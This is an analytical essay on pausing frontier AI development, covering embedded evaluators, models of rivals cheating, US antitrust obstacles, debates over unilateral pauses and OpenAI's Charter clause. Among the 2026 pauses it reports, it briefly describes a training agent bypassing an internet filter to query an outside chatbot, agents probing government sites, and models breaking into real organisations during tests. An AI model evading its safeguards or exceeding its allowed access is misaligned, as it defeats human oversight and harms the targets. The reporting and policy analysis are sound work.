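A conditional pause needs someone who can see whether companies have stopped, and embedded evaluators come closest so far. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and they would check safety practices and report incidents as they happened.

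That could fill a gap in Anthropic's policy, which leaves the company to judge its rivals' progress largely from outside. A single organisation with staff inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could compare the three without revealing any company's secrets to the others. If it could also order a pause, it would be the mutual auditor of the 2023 scheme. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered to give evaluators that power.

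So far, evaluators seem to have received less access than they were promised. By early December, thezvi reports, the laboratories were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. Alaga and Schuett had anticipated this problem, including the risk that an auditor would be easier to steal from than a laboratory. The problem is more serious during a pause, because a company doing forbidden research would have a strong reason to classify it as a trade secret.

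Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The magazine also objects to METR because one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The payment to Accenture seems more worrying, because an evaluator with that much revenue at stake may hesitate to report that its client broke a pause. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that outside auditing remains voluntary and under the companies' control until they settle and publish the terms.

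### Whether rivals would keep the promise

Clark and Favaro wrote in June that the main difficulty is that companies can hide training runs much more easily than countries can hide missile silos, and a company that keeps working while the others pause could take the lead.

*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon at the research institute RAND, is a formal study of that problem. Its model of rival states racing towards AGI (artificial general intelligence) has two stages. First, each state chooses how much more closely to oversee its own AI industry than it would for domestic reasons alone. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state chooses whether to comply with an agreement to hold back, cheat on it in secret, or race openly. Neither state can directly observe what the other does.

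A state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe has some reason not to cheat on a pause, even if no one is watching, because cheating raises the risk of one. But this doesn't deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first. To stop that state, its rival must be able to detect the cheating and punish it. Detection depends on each government being able to monitor its own companies, since a government that can't see what they are doing can't prove to anyone else that they have stopped.

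The prospect of being caught deters a state less as AGI seems closer, because its rival has less time left to punish it. The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than RAND's model. Suppose cheating is worth 12 points to a state, and its rival takes 2 months to notice and can then impose a penalty of 3 points a month until AGI arrives. The penalties outweigh the gain only if AGI is more than 6 months away when the cheating starts.

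- With 10 months to go, punishment lasts 8 months and costs 24 points, so cheating doesn't pay.
- With 5 months to go, it lasts 3 months and costs 9 points, so cheating pays.
- With 3 months to go, even a rival that noticed at once could impose only 9 points, so better detection wouldn't help.

A penalty that continued after AGI arrived could restore the incentive to cooperate. At 5 months, a penalty worth more than 3 points would be enough. RAND therefore recommends tying what states get after AGI to how they behaved before it, and making those arrangements while ordinary punishment still works. This recommendation follows directly from the model, but it may be RAND's least practical, because it is hard to see how anyone would enforce a penalty against a state that had just gained a decisive advantage.

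A leader will most want a pause when its next system looks powerful enough to be dangerous, but by then its rivals may also think they are close to winning. An agreement made earlier, with checks already running, is more likely to succeed than one proposed in an emergency. For a similar reason, the signatories of the July letter asked for the tools before anyone needed them.

A second model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, also treats the race as a contest between two players. It varies the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes its four outcomes: both players pause, both race, both prefer a pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up. The last should worry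 a leader most. In this model, it goes away when the player behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting off that player's chips doesn't have the same effect.

If that is right, evidence of danger could do more to bring about a pause than export controls. But both models emphasize fear partly because their designers assumed that the players care about the cost of a catastrophe. Neither model is evidence about what any government has done.

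RAND's results also apply only partly to companies. Rival companies in the same country have a government that can inspect and fine them, while rival states have no comparable authority above them. That government could keep punishing a company after AGI arrives, as long as it still has power over the company. But a company can't mandate national oversight, and a fine may be small compared with the value of winning. The model applies most directly to Amodei's third step, in which governments would make the promises.

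How easily anyone can check a pause depends on what it forbids. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, as they could tests in the atmosphere. Amodei compared his speed limit to Cold War limits on missiles, but countries can count missiles by satellite. The New Indian Express' columnist points out that a data centre training a successor model looks just like one answering questions from the outside. A ban on releases would be easy to monitor, but a rival could finish its next system in secret and release it the day the pause ended.

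The same difficulty affects research that needs little computing power. Alaga and Schuett warned that developers might keep improving their algorithms during a pause and then make a sudden jump when they could train large models again. A leader could also falsely claim to have found a danger to hold its rivals back, and a company that was behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett relied mainly on open testing and whistleblowers to discourage false alarms.

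### Why American law may forbid the agreement

Even companies that trusted one another might not be legally free to agree to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are so plainly harmful that courts condemn them "per se", without examining their effects.

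A pacing agreement could look like a restriction of output, since competitors would be agreeing to produce better models more slowly. Holland & Knight's lawyers think that if a court saw it as a bare agreement to produce less, a safety argument probably wouldn't save it. In a 1978 precedent, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe work.

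The legal risk depends on how the deal is worded and structured. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capabilities with an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it is not a conditional pause. A company may slow down by itself and tell the public why. The legal danger comes from making one company's decision depend on another's, which is what the leader wants from the deal.

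Alaga and Schuett suggested that companies could reduce the antitrust risk by making their promises without consulting each other and learning of dangerous test results through an auditor. But a company that publicly promises to stop if a rival stops seems to be making an offer, and a court might treat the rival's matching promise as acceptance. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also bans agreements that restrict competition.

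Existing American antitrust protections don't cover an agreed slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and protects companies that notify the government from triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight calls this only partial protection. The Act was written for competitors that pool research, and its definition of a joint venture generally excludes promises to limit members' other research.

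Companies have more freedom to share warnings. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, as long as companies kept away from prices, output and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for reporting dangerous model behaviour, but not for agreeing on release dates or the speed of research. The agencies withdrew their broader guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced it by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

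In September, the companies seemed to contradict each other about whether they needed a waiver to hold safety talks. Amodei wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and government support for agreements on pacing. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. Both could be right, since they were describing different conversations.

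FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that established companies would use the two together to keep newcomers out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few firms from one country would set limits for everyone else. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law had room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

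A favourable letter from the department would help by showing how the government intended to enforce the law. But state attorneys general and private companies could still sue, and a judge could disagree with the department. Only Congress can write a new exemption.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The proposal, from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

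Neither kind of exemption appears to have become law by early December. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the Banks–Schiff provision passes, it will protect companies that warn one another about a dangerous system, but they will need some other protection if they then agree to stop building similar ones.

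## Stopping first and resuming if nobody follows

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slowdown, but a company may slow down by itself and explain its reasons in public. In a unilateral pause, the leader stops without waiting for promises from others and hopes that rivals or governments will respond. It can stop indefinitely or say in advance what would make it start again.

If the leader pauses indefinitely and nobody joins, it falls behind. With the 4-month lead and 10 months of checking from the earlier example, the leader would finish its checks on a system about 6 months behind the frontier.

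### Alexander's case against stopping alone

By the start of November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had published *Against SURA*. He coined SURA to stand for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter, quoted the definition in a reply. It has three parts, about companies, employees and countries that take the danger of misaligned AI seriously:

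- The companies must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- The employees must quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors.
- The countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to continue.

Alexander's complaint was that people who hold this position have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

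In Astral Codex Ten's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause with enforceable checks, while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter concedes that a unilateral pause wouldn't work.

*Against SURA* sorts strategies into two groups. Under Plan A, people work for a global pause. Plan C covers everything else. In its best version, the most careful companies build powerful AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only when a careless rival is about to overtake them. Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts it will happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance depends on Plan C. He argues that if careful companies stop, careful employees resign, and the global pause never comes, the careless companies will be in front, with fewer people working on alignment. Anthropic gives much the same argument for not pausing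 alone, and Alexander also applies it to individual employees and whole countries.

### Replies from Zvi and Habryka

In his reply of 2 November, Zvi accepted that a global pause is the best outcome and may not happen, and he called this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepted that SURA would hurt Plan C if every careful person and company carried it out, but he doubted that smaller steps do the same harm. If one company stops for a while, or a few researchers resign and explain why, careful development may lose little, and the publicity may help both plans. He thought few people held the full position Alexander was attacking.

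Zvi also objected that it is wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone, whatever a rival would do. He accepts that a cost-benefit calculation might justify doing it, but he wants people who make that argument to admit what they are doing.

In an exchange that Zvi reprinted, Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with "an expected 6-12 month lead". Alexander explained that he puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and that a well-run Plan C would be a much better world than the one he expects, so its risk should be a little under half of that. This is an estimate of how much better a good plan would be than an average one, not a separate reason to believe that 6 to 12 months is long enough, which was Habryka's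 objection.

A single company is also unlikely to have that much time. By public measures, the lead on released systems is about three to four months. In his essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So 6 to 12 months looks more like the lead of the American companies as a group. One company could use all of that time only if the others also held back, which would require some of the cooperation that Plan C is meant to work without.

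### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, answered Alexander on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He describes a version of stopping first that he thinks survives the criticism. One frontier company announces that it has stopped capability work, which may mean all frontier training runs, or those runs plus the small-scale research that feeds into them. The company defines the pause itself, based on how it already divides work between teams, and invites other companies and governments to help tighten the definition later so that they can adopt it too. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

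This answers two of Alexander's worries, because the careful people stay inside a frontier company and the company doesn't give up its position for good. Suppose the example leader stops for 2 months and says it will stay stopped only if its rival joins. If the rival does, the leader has 2 months of lead left and can finish the other 8 months of checking. If the rival doesn't, the leader resumes with a 2-month lead and 2 months of checking done. Anthropic's rule would leave the leader in the same position if the leader counted only leads of 2 months or more as significant. So the limited pause uses up about as much of the lead as checking without announcing it, and also gives rivals a chance to follow. The pause uses up more of the lead if AI is speeding up the rival's research.

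An earlier proposal, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, relied on the same idea that a short pause loses little ground. According to the proposal, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might not follow but were unlikely to catch up much in that time, and a pause could make serious talks with China possible.

The weakness of this strategy is that a rival can wait out the pause. If it knows that the leader will resume in 2 months, it has little reason to pause too. A longer pause puts more pressure on the rival but uses up more of the lead. A company that pauses, gets no response and resumes may also teach its rivals to ignore its next pause.

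Irving also argued that a conditional promise may not be easier to get from a company than a unilateral pause, even though a company willing to stop alone would presumably also stop if others did. A company stopping alone only has to decide about its own work, while one that makes the conditional promise has to decide later whether its rivals have really stopped. It would have to rely on ambiguous evidence and guesses about their strategy, and Irving thinks companies rarely act on evidence like that.

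That is a good point about starting a pause, but his version has the same difficulty at the end, when the company must judge whether others have followed. Uncertainty has a different effect then, because the company has already stopped and needs a reason to start again. Setting a fixed date for resuming avoids the difficulty but makes it easier for rivals to wait out the pause.

### How likely rivals must be to follow

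In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post about Anthropic's later delay, RogerDearnaley gave a numerical argument against stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company goes ahead quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet.

Stopping first is a bad bet only if rivals are unlikely to follow. Suppose a pause that everyone joins has a 95% chance of going well, and rivals follow with probability *p*. If the company never resumes, its overall chance is 0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*), using the reader's 60% for the case where rivals don't follow. That is higher than the reader's 80% only when *p* is above 57%. In Irving's version the company resumes if nobody follows, so the 60% would change depending on how much ground it lost. The 95% is invented, and the 57% depends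 on it.

| If nobody follows, the company | Chance of a good outcome then | How likely rivals must be to follow |
|---|---|---|
| never resumes | 60% | more than 57% |
| resumes after losing a lot of ground | 70% | more than 40% |
| resumes after losing a little ground | 78% | more than 12% |

Someone who thinks rivals are 20% likely to follow should reject the indefinite pause and accept the limited one, which loses little if it fails. They should reject the limited pause too if they share Alexander's optimism about Plan C. If going ahead has a 90% chance of going well and a failed pause lowers that to 88%, the limited pause is worth trying only if rivals are more than 29% likely to follow.

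The two sides therefore disagree about how likely a lone pause is to persuade anyone, how well things would go without a wider pause, and how far a company falls behind by trying. Alexander thinks SURA would reduce even the chance of a global pause, while Zvi expects each additional resignation or pause to increase it. The moral disagreement doesn't fit in the table, because someone who thinks the work is wrong in itself won't continue just because the odds favour it.

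A country may lose less ground by stopping than a company would. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December, estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They train on American models' answers, copy proven methods and draw on the same pool of ideas. If all American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and delaying releases might not shrink it at all. This is weak support, though, for a single American company stopping, because its American rivals could keep advancing and Chinese companies could keep copying them.

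The argument continued through November. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected with no more than medium confidence that Plan C is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan to race ahead and dominate. He thinks both rest on a small group's belief that it is the good side. The plans do differ, because under Plan C the leader is supposed to use its lead for safety. But until it does, a company following Plan C would behave like one racing to dominate, and outsiders would have to trust it to slow down.

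In an answer quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is for the companies most concerned about alignment to arrange a pause among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail. Like Irving, he wants careful companies to try for a shared pause and to keep working if they don't get one. The two differ mainly over whether one company should stop first.

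### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their training before Zvi and Irving wrote their replies. None of these pauses matches Irving's design, but they show what companies stop and what leads them to resume.

In August, OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and it paused its biggest training run to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The biggest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

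Rivals kept releasing models. 9to5Mac reported that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI started rolling out Astra on 3 September, although outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, according to Rodriguez. So OpenAI resumed when it was satisfied with its security, without having verified the model's alignment.

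The second pause came in September and covered more of OpenAI's work. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on the internet addresses it could reach and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web access. As worded, the pause did not cover less capable models or work that used no tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites.

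OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Those releases don't show when the pause ended, because OpenAI could have done much of the training before the pause began.

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. A month earlier, the Anadolu Agency had reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Other training continued, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post.

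### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's next pause came closer to stopping first. On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of text. Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

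UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during the delay Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the weights (the trained parameters) harder to steal. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

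Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It then put further general releases of frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait longer.

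Google released four Gemini 4 models during these weeks, between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay. Google claims that the last of them, Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* on 19 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis. The older GPT-6 Astra had been eight points behind in mid-November. The delay did not cause the gap to narrow, since OpenAI must have trained its model earlier. But Anthropic held back while its nearest competitor was catching up, which is better evidence of its willingness to make sacrifices for safety than a pause with a large lead would have been.

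It is hard to establish how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also already told investors on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. Tech Trenches still believes that there was some real delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only for show.

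The delay seems to have cost Anthropic's investors little. The company's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose by about 7% on the day of the essay. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic had already given up more for the sake of caution in the spring, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and, in Amodei's estimate, probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But that delayed a model's release, and training could continue in the meantime.

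### What rivals would have had to see

These pauses are weak evidence about whether rivals follow a company that stops first. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August, but each was dealing with its own security problem. RogerDearnaley noticed a similar coincidence in the autumn, when OpenAI's safety problems slowed it about as much as Anthropic then chose to slow itself.

Neither company presented its pause as an offer to rivals. To test Irving's proposal, a company would have to announce its pause as it began, say what it wanted rivals to do, and make its decision to resume depend on their response. Anthropic did not publicize its delay prominently until 30 November, weeks after deciding on it, and will resume when it is satisfied with its own security and alignment. If Google had stopped training the next day, Anthropic's terms would not have required it to wait any longer.

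The pauses were also short and partly hidden. To respond to a six-week delay, a rival would have had to find out about it, decide and stop its own runs before January, without being able to see whether Anthropic's run had stopped. Google's releases don't show that it refused to join, since a company can release models it has already trained while it pauses training the next ones.

Other unilateral steps have spread. Amodei says this is because good practices help with hiring. In a passage that Zvi quotes from the second essay, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies usually then take more interest. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI matched the promise within hours of hearing it. But a company gives up much less by admitting an evaluator than by stopping training,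 and it doesn't fall behind by copying the practice.

Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. That would be a true unilateral pause, and it wouldn't depend on rivals. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognise that point or why it would then stop, and the essay gives no test for when that point has been reached.

### Altman and Brockman's statement

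A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes the two principles they propose. The first is that the industry should limit how much smarter than people AI can become, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. The industry should raise this limit as safety measures and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

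They suggest using perplexity as part of the measure. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. If a text has *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave the *i*-th actual token a probability *pᵢ*, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would combine it with other tests. It has decided to publish its own progress on perplexity even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

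If every developer published its perplexity on the same text, each could see whether the others' base models were improving, which could supply some of the evidence about rivals that Irving says companies lack. But a developer could leave its newest model out of the figures. Perplexity also mainly measures what a model gains from pretraining, so a company could make its systems much more capable through later training without changing the score much.

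For the first threshold, OpenAI would mainly ask whether people can still monitor the model. Pachocki had warned in September that monitoring was getting harder, so the test is directly relevant to the leader's problem.

Altman and Brockman did not offer to stop anything. They said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the same statement they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. Like Amodei's promise to stop, this promise has no published trigger, although the capability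 thresholds could become one if OpenAI put numbers on them.

The response has been modest so far. In early December, Zvi's *AI #197* reported that OpenAI had suggested using perplexity to understand progress and help pace it. No other developer appears to have announced a matching delay or adopted the thresholds by then.

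## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a rival

In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping that rival. A company that only stops competing does nothing to make the rival's system safer.

### The clause and its trigger

In its Charter, a short statement of principles from its days as a nonprofit laboratory, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It made the promise because it worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but said that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

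To apply this stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI has to decide whether another project is close to AGI, whether it will get there first, and whether it is careful enough to deserve help. The two-year test applies only to the first question, and OpenAI could choose a different test because it offered this one as an example.

The clause requires nothing of a leading developer while it stays ahead. If its lead runs out and a careful rival is about to pass it, the leader has to stop competing and help that rival. A leader would gain most from the clause if its nearest rival had made the same promise, because that rival would then stop racing and start helping.

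### From the 2018 Charter to the 2026 principles

For several years, a contract backed the promise. OpenAI ran its business through a company that its nonprofit controlled. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, quotes that company's operating agreement, which put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise as evidence that its structure gave it the right incentives.

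In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The proposal did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, spent about a year negotiating changes. The nonprofit kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the conditions included the Charter. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is a little firmer and lists the company's use of those principles as one of OpenAI's commitments.

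In March 2026 critics argued that the condition for OpenAI's promise had already been met. Their argument depends on a forecast that AGI is probably less than two years away, a rival that will reach it before OpenAI, and agreement that the rival is careful. OpenAI can dispute each part. It can forecast a later date, and it can point out that scores for released models, which can shift within days, are poor evidence of who will build AGI first. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a careful rival, but the Charter doesn't name any candidates or specify who would choose them.

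On 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* and left out the promise to stop competing and assist a rival. In the closest passage, he predicts periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment problems before going further. This could mean a joint pause, or OpenAI helping another developer or receiving its help, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. Altman also promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change. He gave no reason for the omission, though his principle of resisting the concentration of power could explain it. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of the promise and linked it to a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold.

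OpenAI has not announced that it is withdrawing the Charter, which was still on its website in late June. By then OpenAI (2026) was telling policymakers that the five new principles guided its work.

### Whether anyone can enforce it

The Charter therefore remains published, and California can probably make OpenAI keep it that way. A San Francisco court hears disputes under the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. It would be much harder to make OpenAI act on the clause, because the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to carry out any particular principle. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, but not before a change to the Charter.

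In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counted the return of the clause as an important concession and argued that in some circumstances the mission might require OpenAI not to compete. It also acknowledged that the clause would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

Another route is through Delaware's attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, and can take directors to court for neglecting their duties to them. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders, when they decide "safety and security" issues. If stepping aside for a safer rival is such an issue, directors could not refuse on the grounds that it would cost investors money. But Fortune (2026) noted that the company's articles do not define "safety and security".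 Courts also tend to defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and a board could say in good faith that no rival met the test.

The people who would have to decide also have reasons to keep competing. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That rise would be unlikely if the company had just handed its work to a competitor.

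Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But the committee's known powers are to review safety practices and require safeguards, including halting a release. None of these would obviously let it send staff or computing power to another company.

Private lawsuits look no more promising. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, but a federal jury found that he had sued too late, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). A rival that wanted OpenAI's help couldn't sue for it either, because it would have no agreement to enforce.

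So the clause depends almost entirely on OpenAI's willingness to honour it. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the legal structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that all three resolve conflicts in favour of their financial interests. If she is right, investors would usually win a dispute over the clause. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still held to the promise, and to explain how it would carry it out. OpenAI does not appear to have answered by early December.

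### What help would do to the shortfall

"Assisting" could mean anything from sending a rival a set of tests to merging with it. How useful each kind of help is depends on when the next company outside the arrangement catches up. In the running example, the leader has a 4-month lead and 10 months of checking to do, so it is 6 months short, and a third company is 7 months behind.

| Arrangement | Who catches up first, and when | Shortfall |
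|---|---|---|
| No help | The rival, month 4 | 6 months |
| The rival shares safety methods that save the leader 2 months | The rival, month 4 | 4 months |
| The rival lends half its computing power and slows to half speed | The third company, month 7 | 3 months |
| The rival stops and helps, or merges with the leader | The third company, month 7 | 3 months, or none if pooled staff finish in 7 |
| The leader steps aside in month 4 and helps the rival | The third company, month 7 | 3 months if its checks carry over, 7 if they don't |

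Sharing safety methods is the easiest kind of help, because both companies can keep their products and their capabilities secrets. It also helps if the leader gives its own methods to the rival. That doesn't shorten the leader's checks, but it will make the rival's system safer, and the rival will catch up later if it spends time using the methods.

In this example, lending computing power gives as much time as a merger, because the third company sets the deadline in both cases. It also leaves the lender with less computing power to race with. A full merger, which also features in the scenario *AI 2027*, could do better by putting both companies' safety researchers on one system. They wouldn't necessarily finish much faster, since newcomers have to learn the system first and some tests can't be run in parallel.

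The last row applies the clause as OpenAI wrote it to a leader whose lead has run out. Following the clause can make things worse. The leader has already done 4 months of checking on its own system, but that work may be of little use if the rival's system works differently. The combined team would then have 10 months of checking to do in the 3 months before the third company arrives. The companies would do better to keep whichever system they have checked more thoroughly, even if it is slightly less capable. The Charter doesn't provide for that choice, since it calls for the overtaken company to assist the other's project.

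OpenAI's dealings with SpaceX show that rivals can at least trade under contract. In August OpenAI moved to end a coding tool's access to its models after SpaceX bought the tool, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. In December the two companies agreed to continue under stronger rules on how SpaceX could use the models and their output. This is an ordinary sale between companies that still compete, but help with safety would need similar terms, and these took months to negotiate.

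### A model of the race

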